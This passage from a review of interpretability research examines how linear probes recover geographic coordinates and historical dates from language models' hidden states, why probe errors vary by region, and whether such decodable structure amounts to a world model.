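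A third explanation is that the probe supplies a conversion that the model lacks. A probe is trained on labels to turn a hidden state into degrees or years, but the model has to learn separately how to turn that state into words. Yuchi and colleagues found that a probe fitted to ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. A probe fitted to both reached 0.998. The labels therefore helped the probe find a common scale, and fine-tuning may have helped the models in the same way. A missing conversion could also explain some errors with time. For example, Llama and Mistral failed to compare durations in different units, and Llama made mistakes when turning a correct sum back into a month.

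### How far is London from Paris?

Even if a model used its coordinates correctly, they might be too imprecise for the question. For Llama-2-7B, the median error of the probe's positions is 758 km. Suppose that the errors are independent from place to place and follow the same Gaussian distribution in every direction, with standard deviation σ along each axis. Half of the errors are then smaller than 1.18σ, so

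σ = 758 / 1.18 ≈ 640 km

The distance between two places depends on both positions, so the errors combine. For places far apart, the standard deviation of the distance is

√2 · 640 ≈ 900 km

London and Sydney are about 17,000 km apart, so this is an error of about 5%. London and Paris are only about 340 km apart, so the error is larger than the distance itself. On average, the estimated positions of London and Paris would be about 1,200 km apart, because random errors usually move nearby points away from each other. The estimates would place London north of Paris only about 63% of the time.

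The same calculation works for dates. Using an entity vector, Barenholtz found a median error of 84 years for historical figures. This gives a standard deviation of about 125 years for one person and 176 years for the difference between two. The probe would put two people who died a century apart in the right order about 71% of the time, and two people who died three centuries apart about 96% of the time.

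The median error covers many obscure places, so the errors for London and Paris are probably smaller. If the probe shifted both cities in the same direction, the distance between them would be more accurate than either position.

A model may be more precise than a probe's estimates suggest. When Yuchi and colleagues used probes to estimate two numbers separately and then compared the estimates, the result was no better than chance if the numbers differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on the comparison did much better. The hidden states of those models therefore contained more precise information about how the numbers compared than the separate estimates captured, and the same could be true of places.

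### Good answers without decodable coordinates

A model can also answer well by recalling a fact. Text often states that Paris is at 48.9° north or that London is about 340 km from Paris, and a model can learn such sentences as strings of words and digits. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the coordinates of a landmark. The standard deviations of GPT-4o's answers were about 154 m and 29 m along the two main directions of scatter, and those of Gemini's were under 20 m. Both models also had a systematic error, so the small spread shows consistency rather than accuracy. Even so, answers this consistent look more like recalled digits than estimates from an imprecise internal map.

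This kind of recall seems to be limited to well-known places. When Truong and colleagues gave models a city's name and latitude, their longitudes were within 0.1° of the correct value only 8.3% of the time on average, and 12.4% for the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) likewise reports average errors of more than 200 km when models had to rely on their own geographic knowledge, but only about 35 km in a test of their spatial reasoning.

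Written reasoning can make up for some of these weaknesses. A model that first writes down the latitudes of Portland and Toronto then only has to compare two numerals, which even small models do well. Lehmann and colleagues found that written reasoning made models of all sizes follow their own numerical estimates more closely. In *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), which covers tasks from predicting coordinates to finding paths, small Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing could match models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, especially on the reasoning tasks.

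Good answers of this kind don't show whether the model used a decodable coordinate. For some facts, though, such as the birth years that Heinzerling and Inui edited, the information the model uses to produce the digits overlaps with what a probe reads.

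## Which places and periods do probes locate badly, and why?

Probes make larger errors for places in much of the Southern Hemisphere than for places in Europe or North America. Language models may encode less information about those regions, but a probe can produce the same pattern even if a model encodes every region equally well.

### Accuracy by region and model size

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the Llama-2 experiment to much smaller models. They used the same world list, put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted ridge probes to the hidden state at the end of the name. They tested eleven model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and BERT. Accuracy rose consistently with model size, and even tiny models gave a recognisable map. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters,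 did as well as a Pythia model three times its size.

Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more weights. To test whether this explains the gain, Godey and colleagues concatenated each hidden state with a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. This is a weak control because the copy gives the probe no new directions to use. A probe can split one weight between two identical columns, so duplicating every column has the same effect as halving the ridge penalty.

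In Pythia-1B, probes made the largest errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors were smaller on every continent in larger Pythia models, but the gaps between continents did not narrow significantly. Godey and colleagues compared countries using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference between two countries' errors, divided by twice the average error, so 0 means that all countries have the same error. The coefficient rose with model size, and they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

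This conclusion is about relative inequality. Suppose that one region's squared error falls from 100 in a small model to 20 in a large one, while another's falls from 400 to 200. The gap shrinks from 300 to 180, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.41 because the region with the lower error improved by a larger proportion.

### The pull towards the middle of the map

A least-squares probe pulls its predictions towards the mean of its training labels, and R² determines how strongly. Least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions ŷ, so cov(ŷ, y) = var(ŷ) and R² = var(ŷ) / var(y). For places whose true latitude is y, the average prediction is then roughly

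ȳ + R² · (y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the mean latitude. The prediction falls short of the true value by a share 1 − R² of the distance from the mean.

Suppose the mean latitude is 30° N. Sydney, at 34° S, is 64° from the mean, so a probe with an R² of 0.88 puts it about 8° too far north, and one with an R² of 0.5 puts it 32° too far north. London is only about 21° from the mean, so the same probes put it about 3° and 11° too far south.

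Longitude behaves the same way. Judging by the number of places on each continent, the list's mean longitude is probably between 10° and 15° east. If the mean is 12° east, the better probe would put Sydney in the middle of Australia, and the worse one would put it in the Indian Ocean, south of Sri Lanka. These errors can occur even if the model has no bias against Australia and has as much information about it as about other places. The probe is well calibrated in the usual sense, since the places it puts at 26° S have an average true latitude of about 26° S.

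The pull accounts for a share 1 − R² of the total squared error, or half at an R² of 0.5 and 12% at 0.88. Errors should therefore depend most on latitude in weak models. This fits what Godey and colleagues found in the Pythia models, where southern places had larger errors but the correlation between latitude and error slowly weakened as the models grew. The pull doesn't explain the rising Gini coefficient, because a weaker pull would make the errors of different countries more equal if the hidden states were equally noisy for every place. Something else must differ between countries, such as how much information the model encodes about them or how difficult their names are.

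### Oceania, Africa and South Asia

Tests that don't fit a probe avoid this pull. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024) asked models which country a capital or large city is in, and compared city vectors directly. They conclude that generative models have very precise knowledge of Western Europe and Oceania but less reliable knowledge of Africa, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia.

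Probes therefore locate places in Oceania badly, even though models do well on tests of knowledge about them. Oceania doesn't lack training examples either. Among the names that GloVe covers, Barenholtz counts 3,526 places in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. The most likely explanation is the pull towards the centre of the list, because Oceania is far from it. Shared names may also contribute, since Australia has Perth, Newcastle and many other place names in common with Britain.

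The pull toward the mean location can hide poor knowledge of Africa. The mean, at 30° north and 12° east, is in Libya, so a probe that had learned nothing and always guessed the mean would make smaller errors in Africa than in Oceania or the Americas. This may be why Godey and colleagues don't list Africa among the worst regions, although Decoupes and colleagues find that models' knowledge of it is poor.

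The errors in South Asia are stronger evidence of a difference in the model. Delhi is about 65° from the list's mean longitude and New York about 86°, so the pull toward the mean should cause larger longitude errors for New York. But the probe does worse in South Asia than in North America.

The comparison of city vectors needs more caution than the country question. Decoupes and colleagues divide the distance between two cities' vectors by their distance on the ground, after adding 1 to each:

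distortion = (1 + vector distance) / (1 + geographic distance)

Geographic distance runs from 0 to 1, and a distortion below 1 means that the vectors are closer together than expected. If every pair of cities had a vector distance of 0.3, the distortion would be 1.08 for cities with a geographic distance of 0.2 and 0.72 for cities with a distance of 0.8. Remote regions would therefore appear surprisingly close to the rest of the world even if the vectors contained no geography. This formula could partly explain the finding that Oceania is "paradoxically" close to other regions.

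Models' own answers also contain regional errors. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to rate properties such as population density from 0.0 to 9.9, given each location's coordinates, address and a list of nearby places. The rank correlations with true density ranged from 0.55 to 0.76, but the ratings were consistently too low in Africa and India. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain this, since the models could state the populations of these areas when asked for numbers. The models also tended to rate residents' intelligence or morality higher where infant survival was higher, which is a stereotype about people that a coordinate probe doesn't measure.

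### Rare and ambiguous names

Models may know less about places that their training text rarely mentions. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues report in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* that models give some countries too little probability, and this correlates strongly with how rarely the training text mentions them. Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, the text used to train Pythia. Probes did better on places in frequently mentioned countries, but the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. Frequently mentioned countries also tend to lie further north, so these simple correlations can't separate the effect of frequency from that of the pull.

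The researchers counted countries because many place names are ambiguous. Fully is a town in Switzerland, but a search for its name would also find every use of the English adverb. A probe applied to the name alone has the same problem, because the hidden state may reflect the wrong meaning even if the model has information about the town.

Some models also split rare names into more pieces. According to *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), BERT's vocabulary contains 46 of the 67 British cities with more than 100,000 people, but only two of the 92 Nigerian ones, so BERT splits the other 90 into fragments. This matters less for comparisons within Pythia, which splits almost all names.

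Barenholtz's comparison of names with and without a static entity vector roughly measures the effect of obscurity. The table shows R² on test items.

| Representation | Places with a vector, latitude / longitude | Places without | Year of death with a vector | Year of death without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
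| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The drop for dates comes mostly from a narrower spread of labels. The death years of figures without a vector have a standard deviation of 396 years, compared with 482 for the others. Converted to years, Llama's typical error (root mean squared error) is about 204 years for figures with a vector and 224 for those without, while Pythia's is about 250 for both groups. Less famous people are therefore little harder to date than famous ones.

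Barenholtz doesn't report the spread for places, so part of that drop could have the same cause. A missing vector also doesn't reliably show that a place is obscure, because he matched places to Wikipedia articles by name and some matches may have failed.

### Who is on the list

The choice of place names can hide regional differences in probe error as well as create them. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. A village in Yorkshire may pass this filter more easily than a much larger town in Nigeria. If so, the Nigerian places that remain are unusually well known, and the probe's error on them understates its error for Nigerian places in general.

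The list also affects the probe's weights. Least squares counts every name equally, so Britain, with many railway stations on the list, influences the fit more than a country with only a dozen towns on it.

### Historical periods

For historical figures, Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, judging fame roughly by each person's entry number in the database Wikidata. The cap stops recent centuries from dominating the list, but antiquity is still thinly covered. By Barenholtz's counts, the list has about three deaths per year before 1151 and about 36 per year after 1814.

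The pull toward the mean shifts predicted dates much further for people from antiquity than for recent figures. With a mean death year near 1400 and an R² of 0.78, a probe would on average date someone who died in 30 BC about 315 years too late and someone who died in 1950 about 120 years too early.

One of Barenholtz's tests can be used to check how much of the error by period comes from this pull. He replaced each of Llama's predicted years with the average prediction for that person's true century, which raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. This removes the scatter among people from the same century, so the remaining 0.06 is almost entirely systematic error for whole centuries. A pull of 22% would by itself leave 0.22² ≈ 0.05. The pull therefore explains most of the error by century, and little of it can come from the model representing particular periods especially badly.

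For places, by contrast, replacing Llama's predictions with country averages leaves 0.07 of the variance in latitude unexplained. Of that 0.07, variation within countries accounts for about 0.04, and a pull of 12% would account for about 0.01. The remaining 0.02 or so comes from countries that the probe misplaces for other reasons.

### Separating the model from the probe

The same comparison works for a single region. If the region's average error is close to (1 − R²) times its distance from the mean, the pull toward the mean is enough to explain the error. Researchers can also simulate the regional errors to expect if the model represented every region equally well. They replace each hidden state with the place's true coordinates plus noise of the same size everywhere, then fit the usual probe to the usual list of names.

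| Check | Result that suggests the probe | Result that suggests the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate equally noisy hidden states | The simulated errors have the same regional pattern | The real errors are larger in some regions |
| Refit the probe with equal weight for each region | The regional gaps shrink | The gaps remain |
| Ask the model for the country or coordinates | It answers correctly where the probe fails | It makes similar errors |

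A researcher can test the effect of ambiguous names by comparing them with distinctive names from the same region that occur about equally often in text. Adding the country to an ambiguous name would be a poor test, because the probe could then read the country from the prompt.

Models also make errors when asked for coordinates directly. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), Decoupes and Guille asked models for the coordinates of the 1,000 largest towns in mainland France. The most accurate, Mistral-Small-24B, had an average error of 87 km. Some Mistral and Llama models failed to give negative longitudes, so they placed towns in Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian. Brest is at 4.5° west, and dropping the minus sign moves it about 660 km east even if every digit is right.

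Decoupes and Guille also fitted probes to the last layer, using 100 of the towns for training and 900 for testing. The probes did better when the prompt was a question about the town's location than when it was the name alone, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that prompts made little difference. The choice of layer may explain this discrepancy, because the last layer is mainly used to predict the next word, which requires the location only if the prompt is a question about it.

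Asking for the coordinates in French usually worked better than asking in English, although Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. A probe used only with English prompts may therefore understate what a model encodes about France. The multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT did worse than comparable models on the world list, so training on more languages doesn't guarantee better results. That list uses English names, which may disadvantage multilingual models. None of these studies compares the local and English forms of a name, such as München and Munich, so they can't show how much of a regional error comes from the language of the name.

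## Do decodable space and time amount to a world model?

The answer depends partly on what "world model" means. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition. Researchers use the term for systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions, for video generators, and for the internal states of language models. A static map of cities could fit some of these uses but not others.

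### From a map to a simulator

Many definitions of a world model start with a match between the structure of a representation and the structure of the world. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and Paul define world models as representations that preserve the structure of real-world processes. If Seville is south of Madrid and Madrid is south of Bilbao, some relation has to put the internal states for the three cities in the same order, though it doesn't have to be a spatial relation. Yildirim and Paul also require the structure to help produce successful behaviour.

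Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, sets a higher standard. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as (S, A, T, ρ₀), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of possible actions, T gives the probabilities of the next state after each action, and ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. With T, a system can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them. A map of Spain has no T, but it would become part of such a model if the system could also predict that five hours' drive north-east from Seville ends near Madrid.

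*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) sets stricter requirements for a simulator meant to support decisions. Its predictions must change in a sensible direction when an action or premise changes, and they must obey the laws of the domain. The simulator doesn't have to plan anything itself, so a weather emulator can qualify.

A formal definition of a world model can also be too easy to satisfy. *From Tokens to States* argues that every language model that writes one token at a time meets its definition. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the transition adds that token to the text. Even a model with random weights would qualify, but only as a model of a world made of text. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show whether a model represents real places such as Spain.

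The definition that fits probing best comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They leave out actions and ask only whether a network represents the state of the world. Let w be a place, α(w) the text that names it, f the layers that turn this text into a hidden state, and g a probe. The network contains a world model if

g( f( α(w) ) ) ≈ φ(w)

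where φ is a simple description of the world, such as a place's coordinates, and g is also simple, for example linear.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read the description directly from the input. It is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output, so a model trained to print coordinates wouldn't qualify just because its hidden states contain them. It is "causal" if the description in the hidden state predicts some aspect of the network's output.

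For Li and colleagues, perfect accuracy isn't enough to show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a table of move sequences without having a model of the game. Other researchers judge whether a system has a world model by its behaviour, which helps explain why two studies of TaxiGPT, the model trained on routes through Manhattan, reached different conclusions about whether it had a map.

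Li and colleagues say that more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's result counts as a learned world model, because co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography. Whether Llama-2 learned the geography depends on what counts as its input. When it reads "Seville", the input is a few tokens, and a probe on their averaged starting vectors is far less accurate than one on the later hidden states. By that standard, Llama learned much of the geography. But if the input is the whole training text, including its co-occurrence patterns, then much of the geography was already in the data, since probes on static entity vectors come close to Llama's R².

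### What the main authors claim

Gurnee and Tegmark take the question of world models "as literally as possible" by trying to extract a map. They conclude that Llama-2 has the "basic ingredients of a world model", but state that coordinates and dates don't amount to a dynamic causal model. They conjecture that these ingredients underlie a fuller model used for inference and prediction. Their framing is bolder than these conclusions, since they ask whether language models learn superficial statistics or coherent representations grounded in the real world, and report evidence for the latter.

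Barenholtz objects to that last step. Static vectors contain only word associations, yet probes can decode much of the same information from them, so he argues that a probe's success can't show whether a model has a world model or only word associations. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models. Llama's advantage over static vectors could come from a more sophisticated encoding of word associations or from something of a different kind, and he accepts that his comparisons can't fully separate these possibilities. His disagreement with Gurnee and Tegmark is therefore less about what Llama contains than about what a probe can show.

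Karkada and colleagues trace the circles, timelines and maps to regularities in text, but they also write that models use this geometry in their computations and even develop "a form of perceptual grounding", such as a colour wheel learned from text alone. The uses they cite are analogies, addition and line breaks. None involves the location of a city or the date of a historical event, so these examples don't show that a model uses a map of the world.

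### Cities in the Atlantic

Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in October 2023. He had little doubt about their results but sharply disagreed with their conclusion, arguing that a correlation with location is no substitute for a map. He pointed to their own picture, which puts many North American cities in the Atlantic. He quoted the paper as finding "literal world models", a stronger phrase than the "basic ingredients" in the current version.

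The probe alone could have put those cities in the ocean, because it pulls its predictions towards the average location on the list. New York is about 86° west of that average. With an R² of 0.911, the value for the largest Llama-2, the probe would on average place a city that far west about 8° too far east (0.089 × 86). At New York's latitude, that is roughly 650 km out to sea.

Marcus also quotes a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. A researcher would pick a city that the probe puts in the ocean, ask the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly, and check whether the answer matches the wrong position. Davis would bet "very long odds" that it doesn't, and he would count a mismatch as evidence that the model isn't using the map.

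He would probably win, but the result would prove little. If the probe caused the error, a model could give the right answer either by calculating the distance from its own accurate coordinates or by recalling a memorised figure. A fairer version would use pairs of obscure towns. After correcting for the pull towards the average, a researcher could check whether the remaining errors in the probe's positions predict the errors in the model's distances.

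Davis also complains that longitude in this model runs from −180 to 180 without wrapping around. This too is a property of the probe, because Gurnee and Tegmark chose those labels. A linear probe trained on Llama-3 with different labels recovered positions on a globe.

Marcus's demand for new inferences is harder to answer. He asks whether a language model could read an invented fantasy map and work out if a traveller between two kingdoms has to cross a third. His later essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of things in some part of the world. They needn't be complete or always accurate. He argues that language models have none, citing ChatGPT's claim that the comedian Harry Shearer is British, although many sources say he was born in Los Angeles.

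A language model could make such a mistake with an inaccurate world model or with none. *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, a reply to Marcus's earlier criticism of GPT-3, argues that people don't have tidy world models either, just messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. This weakens arguments from isolated errors, but it doesn't show that a language model's patterns approximate a map.

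### When does a matching structure represent something?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that matching structures are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but they wouldn't represent the asteroids. Most philosophers who base representation on matching structure therefore also require the system to exploit the match. The standard example is a set of cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to be active together, and several models of route planning rely on this correspondence.

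A model exploits a match only if its later processing responds to relations between internal states. For latitude, the later layers must respond to the difference between the model's states for Seville and Madrid, not only to each state separately. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* provides some evidence of this, since it concludes that models compare latitudes through the subspaces that encode them.

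The model's success must also depend on how well its internal structure matches the world. This is hard to establish because the structure of text also matches the world. The hidden states for colours or cities might resemble the real ones only because they resemble how people write about those colours or cities.

Williams separates the two with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone notices. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams proposes that training determines which standard applies. Next-token prediction rewards probable text, whereas fine-tuning on human ratings rewards answers for what they mean. This matters here because Gurnee and Tegmark probed the base versions of Llama-2, which Meta had trained only to predict tokens.

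*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more confident, arguing that probing gives compelling evidence that internal states carry information about the world, and that studies of colours and directions show the structure such theories require. Neither point rules out Williams's rival explanation, because text about colours and directions could have that structure too.

### Does an origin in text count against a map?

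Co-occurrence explains how a model could learn a map without direct observation of the world, but the result may still be a map. Similarly, someone who had never visited Greece could draw a rough chart of its islands from ferry timetables.

As Barenholtz argues, the structure's origin in text limits what a successful probe can prove. The structure might also be wrong where associations in text differ from geography. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is in South America, but text about it mentions France, the euro and the French president. A structure that follows these associations would place Cayenne too close to Europe, while one that follows geography would place it near Suriname.

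"Statistics" and "world model" can overlap, however. A model that stored only the distance between each pair of the 39,585 places on the world list would have a table of about 783 million entries, which looks like a huge collection of statistics. Yet these distances fix the layout of the places, apart from rotation and reflection, so the table contains almost the same information as a list of 79,170 coordinates. Word vectors with 300 dimensions are between the two in size, at about 12 million numbers.

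If a model stores places as coordinates, a new town's distances to three suitable known places are enough to calculate its distance to every other place. A model that only looks up distances in a table has to learn each new one separately. Whether a model has a map therefore depends partly on what it can infer from a few new facts.

### How much of the geometry comes from the probe?

The tests that left out whole countries suggest that some of the geometry comes from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes usually got the direction of a missing country right. They couldn't have done this if the hidden states contained only unrelated country labels, so the states must contain some information about which countries resemble each other.

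The distances are less certain, especially for missing continents. The hidden states give better evidence for neighbourhoods than for a common scale across the globe, and word associations would also produce neighbourhoods.

### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model's own format is neither a label for each country nor a pair of axes. They conjecture a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model stores each place as a mixture of its nearest reference points at several levels of detail. A simple version has one level and one dimension, with reference points at 30°, 40° and 50° north. The hidden state for Seville, at 37.4° north, would then contain

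0.26 · v₃₀ + 0.74 · v₄₀

where v₃₀ and v₄₀ are the directions for the two nearest points. A linear probe needs to learn only the latitude of each reference point, and it then predicts 0.26 · 30 + 0.74 · 40 = 37.4. Country labels are the extreme case in which every place has a weight of 1 on a single point. A finer level might add points for parts of Andalusia, and Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more points and more levels, down to the neighbourhoods of cities.

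The conjecture fits several findings. A coarse level would explain why a few principal components put places in roughly the right order. A probe would fail on a continent left out of its training data because it never learned the positions of that continent's reference points. But a curved map or a hierarchy of regional labels could explain the same results, so probe scores barely test the conjecture.

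Examining the mixtures themselves would give better evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest looking for the directions the model itself uses, perhaps with sparse autoencoders, which don't need coordinates as labels. If the conjecture is right, some features should respond most strongly at one location, fade gradually with distance and overlap with neighbouring features across national borders. Features that stop abruptly at a border would suggest country labels instead. De Sabbata and colleagues found spatially patterned features in Mistral-7B, but either kind of feature could produce such patterns.

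An intervention could then shift weight from one feature to its neighbour, and the model's answers about location should move gradually through the area between them. Gurnee and Tegmark also suggest examining a model at different points in training to see whether it organises separate place labels into a geometry suddenly or gradually.

The waves that Karkada and colleagues derive from co-occurrence would be a different format, because each wave extends across the whole map, whereas a reference point matters only nearby. The two formats are hard to distinguish with a linear probe, because enough waves can add up to a local bump and vice versa, so the same coordinates could be decoded from either.

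### The comparison with Othello

The board game Othello allows a much stricter test. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. They could read the board position from the model's hidden states. When they changed the position represented there, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that the representation of the board is linear.

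The same move can occur on many different boards, so a fixed vector for each move can't encode the current position, whereas a fixed vector for each place could encode its location. The model has to work out the position from the whole sequence of moves. The rules of the game also determine which moves should become legal after a researcher edits the represented board. No such rule determines what else should change if a researcher moves Seville 600 km north in the model's representation, since the city's language and currency depend on borders as well as location.

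Marcus wrote in his later essay that the Othello result was the only solid one he had seen for a full model of even modest complexity, though he still called it an "alleged" world model. He contrasted it with chess, where language models made illegal moves despite being trained on vast amounts of text.

Even the Othello model doesn't rely only on its internal board. Li and colleagues cite later studies that found brittle rules of thumb in its predictions, and conclude that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. They speculate that the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model, one that operates only in certain contexts. For example, Llama might compare two latitudes using its internal coordinates but state the distance from London to Paris by recalling a sentence.

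### Tests that could separate a map from associations

Barenholtz recommends testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours suggest. The table lists possible tests of this kind and related ones.

| Test | What simple associations predict | What a map predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the position of Cayenne | A pull towards France | A position near Suriname |
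| Describe an invented town as 900 km north of Madrid, then as 900 km south | Nearly the same position both times, close to Madrid | Brittany, then Morocco |
| Teach the model that a town is further north than it had learned | A change in the taught fact alone | Matching changes in distances and directions |
| Fit a north–south direction in Europe and use it in Australia | An order that may be reversed | The correct order |

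A misleading name by itself is a fairly weak test. The name "Moscow" suggests Russia, but text about Moscow in Idaho also mentions Idaho, so a static entity vector could place the town correctly. Cayenne is harder because the place itself is associated with two continents. Historians are good test cases for dates. Text about Theodor Mommsen, who died in 1903, is full of references to ancient Rome, so a date based on associations could be far too early.

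The mistake about Toronto and Portland in GPSBench is a result of this kind, since the models apparently compared the countries instead of the cities. It is evidence that the models didn't use a precise map to answer that question, though it doesn't show that they lack one.

In the test with an invented town, the two descriptions differ by one word, so averaged word vectors can hardly distinguish them. A researcher could apply a probe fitted to real places to the model's activations where the prompt mentions the town again, and ask the model which country the town is likely to be in. The model would have to answer without writing out its reasoning, because otherwise it could do the arithmetic in written numerals.

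Related results are mixed. Tehenan and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 encodes spatial relations in a prompt, such as "above", but they didn't test distances. In Park's small models, further training on distances to invented cities didn't update a map that all the tasks could use.

Tests with corrected facts also need questions whose answers should stay the same. When Heinzerling and Inui edited birth years, the stated years of death moved too, as a timeline would require. But the edits also had large side effects on other properties, so this is weak evidence that the model inferred the new years of death.

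The most encouraging result so far is that Barenholtz found order within countries after removing country averages from Llama's hidden states. However, some of the order in latitude could come from climate. Northern towns in Europe are generally colder, so a direction for cold weather would put many of them in the right order. In Australia the south is colder, so the same direction would put Hobart north of Darwin. To test this, a researcher could fit the probe only on countries north of the equator and check whether it orders places correctly within countries to the south.
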